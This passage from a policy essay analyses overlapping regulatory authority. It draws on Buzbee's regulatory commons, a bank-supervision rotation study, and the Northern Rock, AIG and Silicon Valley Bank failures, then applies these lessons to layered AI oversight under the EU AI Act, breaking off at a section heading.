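Freeman and Rossi use the phrase *shared regulatory space* for areas where several agencies have powers. They prefer it to "redundancy", which suggests that the agencies are copies of one another. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce American competition law, for example, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal cases.

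Agencies can share this space in several ways. They may have the same function, as in competition law. They may each handle part of a larger task, as the fifteen federal agencies involved in food safety do. They may have different missions that meet in one place, as when border officers patrol land that another agency protects for wildlife. Or an activity may need approval from all of them, as a power line across federal land often does.

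Requiring every agency's approval for the power line gives each one a veto. Like letting more NASA officials stop a launch, this reduces misses but increases false blocks. If the agencies must all agree before *enforcing* a rule, the effect reverses, and a company can avoid enforcement by winning over just one of them.

Freeman and Rossi give several reasons why Congress keeps creating such arrangements. Each committee oversees particular agencies and wants them to have a share of any new power. Members can take credit for popular decisions and blame someone else's agency for unpopular ones. Legislators may also have more public-spirited reasons, such as wanting several kinds of expertise or hoping that an industry will find several agencies harder to influence than one.

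Sharing authority between agencies can also make a political bargain possible. Suppose the president and both houses of Congress would accept a cut in car emissions of 20% to 40%. The environmental agency, acting alone, would demand 60%, and the transport agency would settle for 10%. The president and Congress would reject either agency as sole regulator, but if they give power to both, the agencies may compromise on about 30%. Freeman and Rossi describe this kind of bargain with a diagram rather than these numbers, and they stress that nothing guarantees the agencies will reach such a compromise.

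Other overlaps arise by accident. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that an existing clean air law covered greenhouse gases. The EPA's power over car emissions then overlapped with another agency's power over fuel economy, although Congress had not voted for that combination. A legislature that passes laws one at a time over decades can easily create a system that nobody would have chosen as a whole.

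Once such a system exists, committees, agencies and the groups that benefit from them defend it. Proposals to merge the American securities and futures regulators failed even after the 2008 financial crisis. Freeman and Rossi therefore put more hope in coordination tools, such as required consultation and joint rules, than in mergers.

### The regulatory commons

A serious problem can go unattended even when many authorities are involved. Buzbee (2003), in *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons*, explains why. The title refers to the "tragedy of the commons", in which herders who share a pasture each have a reason to overuse it. In Buzbee's version, regulators share the opportunity to regulate, and the danger is that none of them uses it.

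A problem may go unaddressed when many authorities could act but none has a territory or powers that match it. For example, smoke may cross a border, or a harm may have causes that fall under several departments. People who want something done don't know whom to ask, so they spread their complaints among many offices, and each office sees only a little public concern. Doing nothing is usually safer for an authority, because it is unlikely to be blamed for inaction, while acting means spending money on an effort that may fail because of what the others do.

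A standard model from game theory, the volunteer's dilemma, shows how far waiting alone can go. Suppose that each of n regulators gains b if somebody deals with a problem, and that acting costs c, which is less than b. A sole regulator will act, because the gain exceeds the cost. If several regulators decide separately and all reason in the same way, each becomes willing to take a chance on the others. They settle into a pattern in which the chance that nobody acts is

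(c/b)^(n/(n − 1))

If the cost of acting is a quarter of the gain, the chance that nobody acts is 6% with two regulators, 16% with four and 21% with ten.

Now suppose any regulator has a 10% chance of being unable to act, perhaps because the industry has too much influence over it. A sole regulator then fails to act 10% of the time. The figures for two, four and ten regulators don't change, because those that can act make up for the others by acting more often. Two regulators are therefore better than one in this example, but three or more are worse. In the model, the regulators can't talk to one another. If they could agree that one will act and another will step in if it doesn't, they would have much less reason to wait.

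Buzbee's theory predicts that shared authority will lead to long periods of neglect with occasional bursts of regulation. A disaster can make the public demand action so strongly that several authorities respond at once, sometimes with strict rules. The same authorities may therefore regulate too little before a disaster and duplicate one another's efforts after it.

### The case for overlap

For much of the twentieth century, administrative reformers treated duplication as waste. Landau, a political scientist, attacked that view in a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He argued that a government with no duplication needs every part to work, which no government can count on. Drawing on the mathematics of reliability, including von Neumann's work, he argued that spare agencies can make the whole more dependable than any one of them. The American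 constitution had already done something similar by dividing power among two legislative chambers, a president, the courts and the states. Landau's argument, like the engineering version, requires that the agencies can fail independently.

In *Parallel Systems* (1985), Jonathan Bendor looked for this effect in public transport agencies in three American urban areas. In Minneapolis and St Paul, two public bodies favoured rival plans for the region. Each had a reason to find the weaknesses in the other's plan, and politicians could compare alternatives that a single agency would have had little incentive to produce. Three urban areas are a small sample, and critics have years to object to a bad transport plan but may not have that long with a failing AI system. But the study identifies a benefit that failure rates do not measure, because a rival can improve an agency's work before anything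 fails.

Overlap may also suit problems that span legal categories. A chemical can poison workers inside a factory and neighbours outside it, and American law treats the first as workplace safety and the second as pollution. *Regulatory Overlap, Overlapping Legal Fields, and Statutory Discontinuities* (Aagaard, 2011) examines six cases in which the EPA and OSHA managed their shared powers so that each made the other more effective. The overlap let them smooth out mismatches between laws that Congress had written separately. Aagaard chose cases that went well, so they show that overlap can work but not how often it does.

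The same two agencies have since had a harder time. Congress amended the law on toxic chemicals in 2016, and in 2024 the EPA began issuing rules under it to protect workers. OSHA describes many of its own exposure limits as outdated and inadequate. Without the overlap, workers would have had to wait for OSHA to revise those limits. But lawyers told Bloomberg Law in *Dueling Workplace Safety Rules From Agencies Create Confusion* (2025) that companies and unions needed clearer answers about how the two sets of rules fit together.

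The EPA and OSHA had already made a five-year agreement in December 2024 on how to coordinate, which Kapoor, Civins and Sterling (2025) describe in *What EPA, OSHA Continued Partnership on Chemical Safety Might Mean for Employers*. Some lawmakers wanted to go further. Bloomberg Government reports on a draft bill that would stop the EPA from issuing a chemical rule inconsistent with another agency's. One critic said that the EPA would then have to defer to OSHA's weaker limits. For methylene chloride, this could mean a limit more than twelve times as high as the EPA's.

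Overlap is most valuable when a missed danger would be severe or irreversible and each authority can act alone. Under these conditions, a government would want a second regulator for an AI model capable of attacking hospitals. A second authority can also expose an agency that has grown too close to its industry.

### The case for one responsible authority

The opposing view is that a government should assign each problem to the one authority best placed to handle it. The public then knows whom to blame, and the authority knows it can't pass the blame on. Companies deal with one set of rules and get a final answer. Money that would have paid for a second inspection can go toward improving the first.

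Buzbee's account is the best support for this view. Overlap protects people only if a second authority steps in, and sharing a duty can make that less likely. Aagaard also accepts that overlap may lead each regulator to do less. Landau's calculation assumes that agencies fail by chance, as mechanical parts do, but officials who know about one another can decide to wait for each other to act.

Still, sole responsibility doesn't make an authority competent. If it lacks staff, misunderstands a technology or listens too much to the industry, the public may know whom to blame but have no protection. The Boeing 737 MAX had one main regulator, which depended on Boeing for its information.

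A government can get some of the benefits of both arrangements by naming one authority to act first and another to act if the first fails. Under the US Clean Air Act, states write plans to meet national air quality standards, and the EPA can impose a plan on a state that doesn't produce an adequate one. This reduces duplication because the EPA normally leaves the planning to the state, and it reduces delay because the state knows it has to act first. The arrangement works only if the EPA can tell when a plan is inadequate, so a backup authority needs its own information as well as its own powers.

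### An AI hiring tool and four authorities

Suppose a company sells an AI tool that scores recorded job interviews and gives unfairly low scores to people with speech impairments. Three hundred employers use it, and each turns away four such applicants, too few for any employer to notice a pattern. If one in a hundred of these 1,200 people complains, there will be twelve complaints.

Four authorities have a claim to the case. The data protection authority oversees the use of the recordings, the labour authority oversees recruitment, the equality authority handles discrimination, and a new AI authority regulates the tool. If the complaints divide evenly, each authority receives three and, as Buzbee would predict, none sees a pressing problem. All six failures could arise from this situation.

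| Failure | How it could arise | Which choice bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | All four authorities order their own technical audit of the tool | Overlapping or distinct: one authority could carry out the audit for all |
| Gap in legal power | The equality authority can act only against employers, and the AI authority's powers don't cover tools already on sale | Overlapping or distinct: the legislature has drawn the powers too narrowly |
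| Gap from waiting | Each authority assumes that another is investigating | Coordinated or independent: the authorities could pool complaints and name a leader |
| Different readings | The law requires human review. One authority accepts a recruiter's quick approval of the score, and another expects the recruiter to watch the interview | Coordinated or independent: the authorities could issue joint guidance |
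| Incompatible demands | The equality authority tells the seller to keep data on applicants' disabilities so that it can test for bias, and the data protection authority tells it to delete the data | Coordinated or independent: the authorities could agree on a secure way to keep a limited sample |
| Rival claims | The AI authority clears a corrected version, and the labour authority claims the final say and forbids its use | Overlapping or distinct: the law could say who decides on the tool and who decides on its use |

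Merging the four authorities would probably help by bringing the twelve complaints together, but it would leave other problems unsolved. If none of the four has power over the seller, the merged authority won't have it either. Officials who care most about privacy and those who care most about discrimination would still disagree about the disability data within the merged authority. And if that authority wrongly cleared the tool, applicants would have nowhere else to turn.

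Dividing the work by function looks more promising. A shared technical team could audit the tool once, which would save money and give each authority better expertise than it could afford alone. The authorities could write joint guidance on human review. Each could then enforce its own law. The equality authority would be responsible for opening a discrimination case, and the AI authority would step in if no case had been opened within, say, three months.

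Relying on the shared team would also expose all four authorities to the same mistakes. If the team's test recordings included only fluent speakers, it would find nothing wrong, and all four would accept the mistaken result. The equality authority could guard against this by continuing to take complaints directly from applicants and, with their permission, testing the tool on a few of their recordings.

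## Inconsistent supervision: the record in banking

Authorities that look at the same evidence often reach different verdicts, and in most fields nobody can say how often this happens or which verdict was right. Banking is the best exception, because several supervisors in the United States examine the same banks and rate them on a common scale. Some of those banks later fail, so researchers can compare the ratings with one another and with what happened to the banks.

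### One bank, two examiners

An American bank needs a charter, or licence to operate, from either the federal government or a state. If a state grants the charter, the state's banking department and a federal agency both supervise the bank. The federal agency is the Federal Reserve (the Fed) if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits.

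Examiners visit a bank, read its loan files, meet its managers and give it a *CAMELS rating* from 1 (least concern) to 5 (most). The letters stand for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A rating of 3 or worse means at least moderate concern. Such a rating can raise what the bank pays for deposit insurance and make it harder for the bank to merge or open branches.

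Comparing different supervisors' ratings would normally prove little, because weak banks may seek out lenient supervisors. The Riegle Act of 1994 incidentally removed this problem. To spare banks two examinations a year, it let state and federal examiners alternate every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. A fixed schedule therefore determines who examines a bank next, regardless of its condition. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) treated this rotation as a natural experiment.

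In a 2013 version of the study, Agarwal and colleagues analysed 45,102 ratings of 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010. In simplified form, their model was

rating = bank's own average + effect of the date + β × federal

Here "federal" is 1 if a federal examiner led the visit and 0 if a state examiner did. The first two terms remove lasting differences between banks and the effects of booms and recessions, so β is the effect of having a federal rather than a state examiner. It was 0.095 points, equivalent to about one federal examination in ten giving a rating one point worse than a state examiner would have given. That is almost a third of the usual variation in a single bank's rating over time. The gap was widest for management (0.119), which depends most on the examiner's judgement, and narrowest for liquidity (0.057).

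Federal examiners made 62% of the 5,946 downgrades, and state examiners made 55% of the 2,951 upgrades. According to the published article's summary, federal supervisors downgrade banks "almost twice as frequently" as state supervisors. The overall ratio in the 2013 figures was nearer 1.6 to 1, although it was 2.7 to 1 at Fed-supervised banks. On average, a bank's rating worsened after a federal visit and partly recovered after a state one.

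After a federal examination, banks also held slightly more capital, reported more bad loans and made lower profits, but their lending grew at about the same rate. Stricter examiners make banks admit losses sooner, so the loans had probably not deteriorated. Because some banks began adjusting their books two quarters before a federal visit, the measured differences may understate the real ones.

### Was the stricter examiner right?

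The gap alone doesn't show who was mistaken. In its reply to an early draft, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2012) rejected the assumption that a harsher rating must be correct and argued that state examiners understand local conditions that a national agency may overlook.

The banks' later outcomes mostly support the federal examiners' judgements. The gap was about 40% wider in states with a bank failure rate one standard deviation higher. It was also wider where banks had repaid less of their government aid from the 2008 crisis, and where the FDIC had sold failed banks' assets at steeper discounts. Individual banks whose past gap was one standard deviation larger were 40% more likely to become "problem banks".

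That last result is weaker than it looks because a problem bank is defined as one rated 4 or 5, so the comparison uses examiners' ratings to predict later examiners' ratings. The result did hold after adjusting for the bank's earlier ratings. Failures and unpaid aid are firmer evidence. But a local recession can both ruin banks and make state supervisors lenient, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons can't establish cause.

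They tested three explanations for the gap.

| Explanation | Measure | Link with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| State supervisors protect the local economy | Unemployment | About half as wide again when unemployment was one standard deviation higher |
| | House prices | About a fifth wider when price growth was one standard deviation lower |
| State supervisors lack resources | Spending on training | About a tenth wider when spending was one standard deviation lower, but the evidence is weak |
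| | Examiners who later found jobs in finance, as a sign of skill | About a quarter wider when their share was one standard deviation lower |
| State supervisors are corrupt or too close to banks | Corruption convictions and rankings of integrity | No reliable link |

The first explanation has the strongest support. It also means state supervisors were most lenient in hard times, when delay is likely to be most expensive.

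The evidence against the third explanation is weaker. The study found that states whose examiners more often moved into finance were stricter, which contradicts critics of "revolving doors", who suspect examiners of going easy on banks that might later hire them. But the study used the same figure to measure examiners' skill, so it can't easily separate the effect of skill from that of the prospect of a job in finance. State supervisors were also more lenient with larger banks, which pay them higher fees but also employ more local people and are harder to understand. In a 2012 version of the study, Agarwal and colleagues offered capture by the industry as a partial explanation, but they later dropped it.

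State supervisors also objected to the method. According to CSBS, state and federal examiners talk to each other throughout, often attend the same meetings and rarely issue separate ratings after a disagreement. Esther George, then president of the Kansas City Fed, told Rehm, in *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, that the alternation mainly determines whose letterhead is on the report. This is a fair description of the work, but it doesn't explain the result. Consultation should bring the two sets of ratings closer together, yet they still differed in the same direction for 15 years.

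The 1994 law also let researchers compare supervisors who work together with supervisors who take turns. Before alternation began, both supervisors had overseen these banks in every cycle. Agarwal and colleagues tracked the banks' ratings from two years before alternation began to two years after, and compared them with the ratings of similar banks whose supervision had not changed. Alternation made ratings about 0.08 points more lenient, though it also reduced the banks' expenses.

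A likely reason is that the stricter supervisor prevails when two act together, much as a single reviewer can stop a request when each has a veto. When they take turns, the lenient one is in charge half the time, and federal examiners may not find a problem that begins just after their visit until they return two or three years later. Two overseers can therefore provide less protection than one strict overseer if the lenient one takes over some of the strict one's work.

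### Northern Rock

Differences in ratings measure small, routine disagreements between supervisors. Official inquiries into failed firms show what divided supervision can do in a crisis, although they seldom separate its effect from those of other causes.

Northern Rock was a British mortgage lender that had grown quickly by borrowing from financial markets. Savers' deposits fell from about 63% of its funding in 1997 to 22% in 2006. When those markets froze in August 2007, the bank could not renew its borrowing. On 13 September the BBC reported that it had asked for emergency help, and savers began queuing to withdraw their money. It was the first run on a British bank since 1866, and it ended after the government promised on 17 September to guarantee the deposits.

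Three authorities shared responsibility. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised individual banks, the Bank of England watched the financial system as a whole and could lend to it, and the Treasury controlled public money. When members of the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Bank's governor, Mervyn King, who was in charge, he asked them to define "in charge". The committee's report of January 2008 criticised the three authorities for not planning a guarantee before they needed one.

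Dividing responsibility between authorities slowed the response and probably also weakened an earlier warning. In April 2007 the Bank of England had identified banks' growing dependence on market funding as a danger to the financial system, but only the FSA could make Northern Rock change how it funded itself.

The FSA's failure to supervise Northern Rock properly had much less to do with divided oversight, because nobody else had that job. Its internal audit found in March 2008 that the FSA had set the bank no risk-reduction programme and had extended the period between full assessments to three years. A sole supervisor that worked this way would have missed the problem too. Merging the supervisors would also not have changed the deposit insurance rules, which covered only the first £2,000 in full and gave savers a good reason to queue to withdraw their money.

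Britain abolished the FSA in 2013 and gave the Bank of England the job of supervising banks' soundness. This put responsibility for warnings and the power to act on them in one institution, so a mistaken view inside the Bank could affect both.

### AIG and the choice of regulator

American International Group (AIG) was one of the world's largest insurers. Its Financial Products subsidiary sold *credit default swaps*, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, on nearly $80 billion of complicated securities, many of which depended on risky mortgages. As the securities lost value in 2008, AIG had to hand over cash it did not have. The Fed lent it $85 billion that September, and the government's commitments eventually reached about $182 billion.

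State insurance departments supervised AIG's insurance companies but not Financial Products, and a 2000 law had exempted most such swaps from regulation. Because AIG also owned a small savings bank, or thrift, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which specialised in thrifts, supervised the whole group. The former OTS director told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that as late as September 2008 he had no idea how large AIG's swap liabilities were.

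A financial group could influence who supervised it by choosing which kind of bank to own. If AIG had owned an ordinary commercial bank, the Fed would have supervised the group. It is hard to prove that AIG chose the OTS for its leniency, but the evidence is clearer for Countrywide, a mortgage lender. Agarwal and colleagues cite the commission's finding that Countrywide moved to the OTS in 2007 after its previous supervisors, including the Fed, became more critical of its lending. The OTS had a reason to welcome such moves because it was funded by fees from the firms it supervised.

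Changing supervisors seems to have benefited banks more generally. *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) found that banks received better ratings after they switched charters. These banks also failed more often than banks with the same ratings that had not switched, which suggests that the better ratings were undeserved.

The division of authority contributed to AIG's collapse by letting groups choose a weak supervisor and by leaving nobody with a full view of both the swaps and the insurance companies. But supervisors with undivided authority also missed large risks. AIG's life insurers lost more than $20 billion by lending out securities and investing the proceeds largely in mortgages, although state insurance departments had full power over those companies.

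The strongest federal supervisors did no better with some of the largest banks. CSBS quotes minutes from November 2008, when the federal supervisor of Citigroup's main banks was close to having to shut them for lack of cash but still rated the group's liquidity 3. A single supervisor would have prevented AIG from choosing a weaker one, but might still have trusted the same mortgage securities.

### The remedy that Congress overlooked

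Congress answered the crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which abolished the OTS and required more coordination among the remaining supervisors. Camacho and Glicksman (2020), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, argue that Congress misdiagnosed the problem. Legislators blamed overlapping authority for duplicated work, inconsistent treatment and a race to the bottom, in which supervisors competed to be lenient. But the race to the bottom comes from *distinct* authority, because a bank can escape a strict supervisor only if moving to another one removes it from the first one's reach.

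On this view, Congress should have considered more overlap. If two supervisors had power over a bank regardless of its charter, the bank would gain nothing by seeking out the weaker one. The Riegle Act comparison supports this argument, since ratings were stricter when both supervisors took part every time.

The failure of Washington Mutual, a $300 billion thrift, shows that overlapping supervision gives little protection if the second supervisor isn't free to use its powers. The OTS was the thrift's main supervisor, and the FDIC had backup powers. A congressional investigation largely blamed the failure on delays caused by the two agencies' inconsistent oversight. CSBS replies that the OTS had been the sole regulator for most of the thrift's life, and that the OTS and another federal supervisor had influenced the FDIC's board to severely limit the backup powers.

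Congress did add overlap elsewhere. Gersen, in *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street*, describes Dodd-Frank as making extraordinary use of partly overlapping authority. The act created a council of financial regulators that can place a large non-bank firm under Fed supervision if the firm's distress could threaten the financial system. This closes much of the gap AIG fell into. But an ordinary bank can still choose between charters, the choice Camacho and Glicksman had in mind.

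More overlap would also subject banks to extra examinations, and each supervisor might wait for the other to act. A more limited version would keep the existing supervisors but let an outside one step in automatically when set warning signs appear. Agarwal and colleagues suggest this for Europe, especially for large banks and in hard times, when local supervisors are most reluctant to act.

### Silicon Valley Bank

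Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. Its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 its customers withdrew $40 billion. California's financial regulator closed the bank the next day, when customers were expected to request another $100 billion, according to the Senate Banking Committee.

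Silicon Valley Bank had both a state and a federal supervisor, and they had noticed many of its weaknesses. Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* reports that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In its first review, in April 2023, the Fed concluded that its supervisors had not acted forcefully or urgently enough. California's regulator concluded much the same about its own work that May.

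Little evidence suggests that having two supervisors caused the delay, since the Fed could have acted alone. The state supervisor added little independent protection because the two worked together and shared their findings, but removing it would not have made the Fed quicker. A sole supervisor with the same habits would probably have failed too.

Decision-making was divided within the Fed, however. The Fed commissioned a review from the consulting firm Starling Trust Sciences. In its initial findings, released in September 2026, the firm blamed a culture of risk aversion and the spreading of decisions among many supervisory staff, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said that supervisors "knew, or should have known" about the risks a year before the collapse, as *Regulatory risk aversion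 contributed to SVB failure* (2026) reports. A single organisation can therefore have the same trouble as several if none of its staff feels responsible for acting.

Two other layers failed. McMurray reports in *Did "inadequate talent" lead to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank?* that Fed staff told Starling the bank's own risk specialists, its second line of defence, were few and lacked expertise. KPMG, the outside auditor, completed its audit 14 days before the bank failed. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2025) found that KPMG had not acknowledged at least six factors known to it that could threaten the bank's survival.

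The inquiries disagree about the role of deregulation. The Fed eased its requirements for banks of this size in 2019. According to Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), the Fed's first review found that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient. The Starling review does not list deregulation among the causes.

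Critics have questioned the independence of both reviews. A letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in June links Starling to Randal Quarles, the former Fed official who designed the 2019 changes, and notes that Bowman voted for them. In the first review, the Fed examined itself, and Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution complains in American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* that the review never mentioned that the bank's chief executive sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised the bank. The disagreement matters less for layered oversight than for bank regulation, because both reviews found that supervisors had enough evidence and did too little with it.

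In testimony to Congress published on 30 November 2026, Bowman said the Fed was restructuring its supervision, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026). Another layer of oversight still has a gap. The Securities and Exchange Commission reviews the disclosures of public companies, but GAO found that 11 public banks escape this review because they have no parent company. Two of the three banks that failed in spring 2023 also had no parent company.

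### The cases that nobody investigates

Bank failures lead to inquiries, but if a second supervisor notices what the first one missed and the bank recovers, there is usually no inquiry and often no public record. The famous failures are therefore a biased sample for judging layered supervision, because they include only the cases that every layer failed to stop.

If 1,000 banks have a dangerous weakness, the first supervisor misses 100 of them, and the second catches 80 of those, then 20 banks fail. Investigators who study those failures will find that both supervisors missed the weakness every time. The second supervisor will look useless, although it prevented 80 of 100 failures. If it had caught nothing, investigators would have found much the same thing in each of the 100 failures. Only the number of failures would differ, and in practice nobody knows how many there would have been without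 the second supervisor.

Such successes are especially hard to count in banking. CSBS says that supervisors resolve many problems without a downgrade or formal action. Ratings are confidential, so outsiders can't look for cases in which one examiner corrected another. Amit Seru, who co-wrote *Inconsistent Regulators*, told Rehm that the confidential analysis took place inside the Fed. Two of his three co-authors worked in the Fed system, and California's banking commissioner called this a source of bias. Seru replied that the Fed had not influenced the paper, but few outsiders can check this.

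The rotation study largely avoids the selection problem because it includes ordinary examinations of banks that never failed. But it measures how strict supervisors are, not how many failures a second supervisor prevents. To estimate that, supervisors would need to record every case in which one of them overruled another, then follow the banks to see who was right. The record would have to include false blocks, in which a second supervisor forces a healthy bank to cut back.

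The bias can also favour layered oversight. An agency that wants a larger budget has a reason to publicise its rescues, and it may count banks that would have survived anyway.

### How far the lessons carry over to AI

AI has no equivalent of the CAMELS scale. One evaluator may report how often a model helps with a cyberattack, and another may judge whether a company's safety argument is convincing. Their conclusions can differ because they assessed different things, so the difference wouldn't show that either was lenient.

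There are also too few leading AI companies to repeat the banking study. If evaluators differed as much as bank examiners do, and ratings varied as much, researchers would need about 170 examinations by each kind of evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. With ten companies each examined twice a year, that would take about 17 years, and models and tests would change many times in that period.

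The lessons about incentives can be applied with less data. An AI company that can choose its outside evaluator may prefer a lenient one, and an evaluator that hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient. A regulator can remove that choice by assigning evaluators on a fixed schedule. A government may also hesitate to restrict a company that brings it jobs and investment, particularly in a recession.

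In the running example, the regulator could ask two evaluators to test the same model against the same list of dangers and record their verdicts separately before they confer. It could then note which of them changed its verdict and whether later incidents proved the change right. A handful of cases wouldn't support statistics like those from banking, but the record would include corrections that inquiries into failures leave out.

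## Layers of AI supervision in the European Union

The European Union's main law on AI, the AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024), assigns most of the oversight roles described so far to named bodies. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages until August 2028. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of these duties and gave more power to the European Commission, the EU's executive.

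### Who checks what

The Act treats models and systems separately. A *general-purpose AI model*, such as the kind behind a chatbot, can do many tasks. An *AI system* is a finished application, which may contain such a model. The *provider* is the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market, and a *deployer* is an organisation that uses a system in its work. The strictest rules for systems apply to *high-risk* ones, such as those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or keep a machine from injuring people.

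| Layer | Its job | Main articles |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Manages risks, tests and documents the system, and declares that it meets the requirements | 9–17, 43 |
| Notified body, an independent testing organisation that a member state has approved | Examines some high-risk systems before they go on sale | 28–39, 43 |
| National market surveillance authority | Investigates systems, orders corrections or withdrawals, and imposes fines | 70, 74, 79–83, 99 |
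| Sector regulator | Acts as the market surveillance authority for products or firms it already supervises | 74(3), 74(6) |
| Fundamental rights body, such as an equality authority | Obtains documents from the market surveillance authority and can ask it to test a high-risk system | 77 |
| AI Office, part of the Commission | Supervises general-purpose models and some systems built on them | 75–75d, 88–94 |
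| European AI Board, with a representative of each member state | Advises and coordinates, but can't overrule an authority | 65–66 |

These layers offer less protection before a product goes on sale than the table might suggest. Article 43 requires a notified body to assess some products and some biometric systems, such as face recognition. For the other high-risk uses on the Act's list, including recruitment and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system. The public authorities all act mainly after this assessment, so they can correct a provider's mistake but will seldom prevent it.

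### One credit score, several supervisors

Suppose a bank builds a system that estimates whether loan applicants will repay, using a general-purpose model from an AI developer. The Act's layers would apply in this order:

1. The developer gives the bank technical information about the model, and the AI Office supervises the developer (Articles 53 and 88).
2. The bank, as the system's provider, tests it, declares that it complies and registers it in an EU database (Articles 43 and 49).
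3. The bank, as deployer, assesses how the system could affect people's rights and assigns trained staff to oversee it (Articles 26 and 27).
4. The country's financial supervisor acts as market surveillance authority (Article 74(6)).
5. A rejected applicant can complain to that authority and ask the bank to explain the decision (Articles 85 and 86). The equality authority can obtain the system's documents and open its own case under discrimination law.

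The bank's duties in the second and third steps don't apply until 2 December 2027, so this arrangement is still untested in practice. The set of supervisors also depends on which companies are involved.

| Who provides the scoring system | Whose model it contains | Who supervises the system's provider | Who supervises the bank as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank | An AI developer's | National financial supervisor | National financial supervisor |
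| The bank | The bank's own | National financial supervisor | National financial supervisor |
| An AI developer | The developer's own | AI Office | National financial supervisor |
| A software firm | An AI developer's | A national authority, though Article 74(6) doesn't clearly say which | National financial supervisor |

The AI Office supervises the model itself in all four cases. In the third case, two authorities share supervision of a single system. If the score treats people with short credit histories unfairly, the AI Office can order the developer to correct it, and the financial supervisor can order the bank to stop using it. The Act requires the two to cooperate but doesn't specify whose finding prevails. If the national supervisor restricted the system itself and another country objected, the Commission would decide whether the restriction was justified. Because the AI Office is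 part of the Commission, the Commission might be judging a dispute involving its own staff.

### The line between model and system

According to the Act's preamble, a model becomes a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. This distinction is easy to apply in principle but harder when something goes wrong, because the fault may come from the model or from the components added to it.

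If the bank's system gives lower scores to applicants with foreign names, the cause might be the model's training or the bank's instructions to it. *Article 74* of the EU AI Act lets the financial supervisor see all the documents and data used to develop the system. The supervisor can also see the source code if it needs it to judge compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. But much of the explanation may lie inside the developer's model. Article 75(3) lets a national authority ask the AI Office to obtain information about the model, and the Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. The national authority depends on another overseer to decide what it needs to see, much as the FAA depended on Boeing.

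The Act may leave a gap here. Its rules for general-purpose models cover documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, large-scale risks, but they don't require a model to judge borrowers fairly. The AI Office could find that the developer had followed every rule, while the financial supervisor found that the bank had broken one. If the bank couldn't fix the model itself, it would have to stop using the system or find another model. That would protect applicants at that bank, but the model would still have the fault, and other companies would have to discover it for themselves.

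Some boundary cases are clear. If a bank uses a general chatbot to score borrowers, Article 25 makes the bank the provider of a new high-risk system, which the financial supervisor then oversees. The chatbot's developer must normally give the bank information and technical access, unless it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of use can therefore remove much of the help the bank would need to check its own work.

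### Who decides what is high-risk

The provider classifies its own system first. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the high-risk list if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. A tool that copies figures from payslips into a form might qualify, but one that uses those figures to rate the applicant would not, because the exemption never covers *profiling*, the automated evaluation of a person. The provider must write down its reasoning and register the system, and Article 80 lets the market surveillance authority overrule the provider's classification.

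Different countries' authorities may still classify the same tool differently. If one of them restricts a system that is also on sale elsewhere, and the provider doesn't correct the problem, Articles 79 and 81 set out what happens:

1. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states.
2. They normally have three months to object.
3. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must restrict the system too.
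4. If another country objects, or the Commission believes the measure breaks EU law, the Commission decides whether it was justified, normally within six months of the notification.

This procedure is close to the rule that any one reviewer can stop a request, and the Commission can correct false blocks. A single strict authority can start a ban that covers the whole EU. The procedure doesn't deal directly with misses, since it begins only when an authority has acted. If one country wrongly clears a system, another has to open its own investigation.

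Under Article 82, an authority can also act against a system that meets every requirement but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. This safeguard matters because the people who wrote the requirements may have overlooked a danger that every provider and notified body then overlooks too.

### Products that already have a safety law

Lifts, toys and medical devices had safety laws and inspectors long before the AI Act. For most such products, the Act adds its own requirements but leaves supervision with the product's existing authority, unless a member state chooses another. The manufacturer goes through one assessment covering both laws. If a system is high-risk both as part of a product and because of its use, the procedure in the product law applies.

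One rule therefore settles each of the obvious conflicts, though with some loss of expertise. Notified bodies that specialise in lifts or medical devices may also assess the AI inside them if an earlier review covered certain requirements for independence and competence. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for approval under the AI Act itself, so until then a body may be assessing AI without having gone through the Act's full approval process.

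The Omnibus went further for machinery, such as industrial robots. It removed most of the AI Act's direct effect on machines and instructed the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus's formal title, says these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 "to avoid a legal gap". The gap will still open if the requirements are late, and late technical standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

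By 2 August 2027 the Commission must also identify cases in which other product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act. It can then limit the Act's overlapping requirements for those products. This would save manufacturers from proving the same thing twice, but how well people are protected would depend on whether the two sets of rules cover the same faults. For example, a rule that a machine must stop when a person approaches can't replace a rule that its camera must recognise people in wheelchairs.

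### Banks and the European Central Bank

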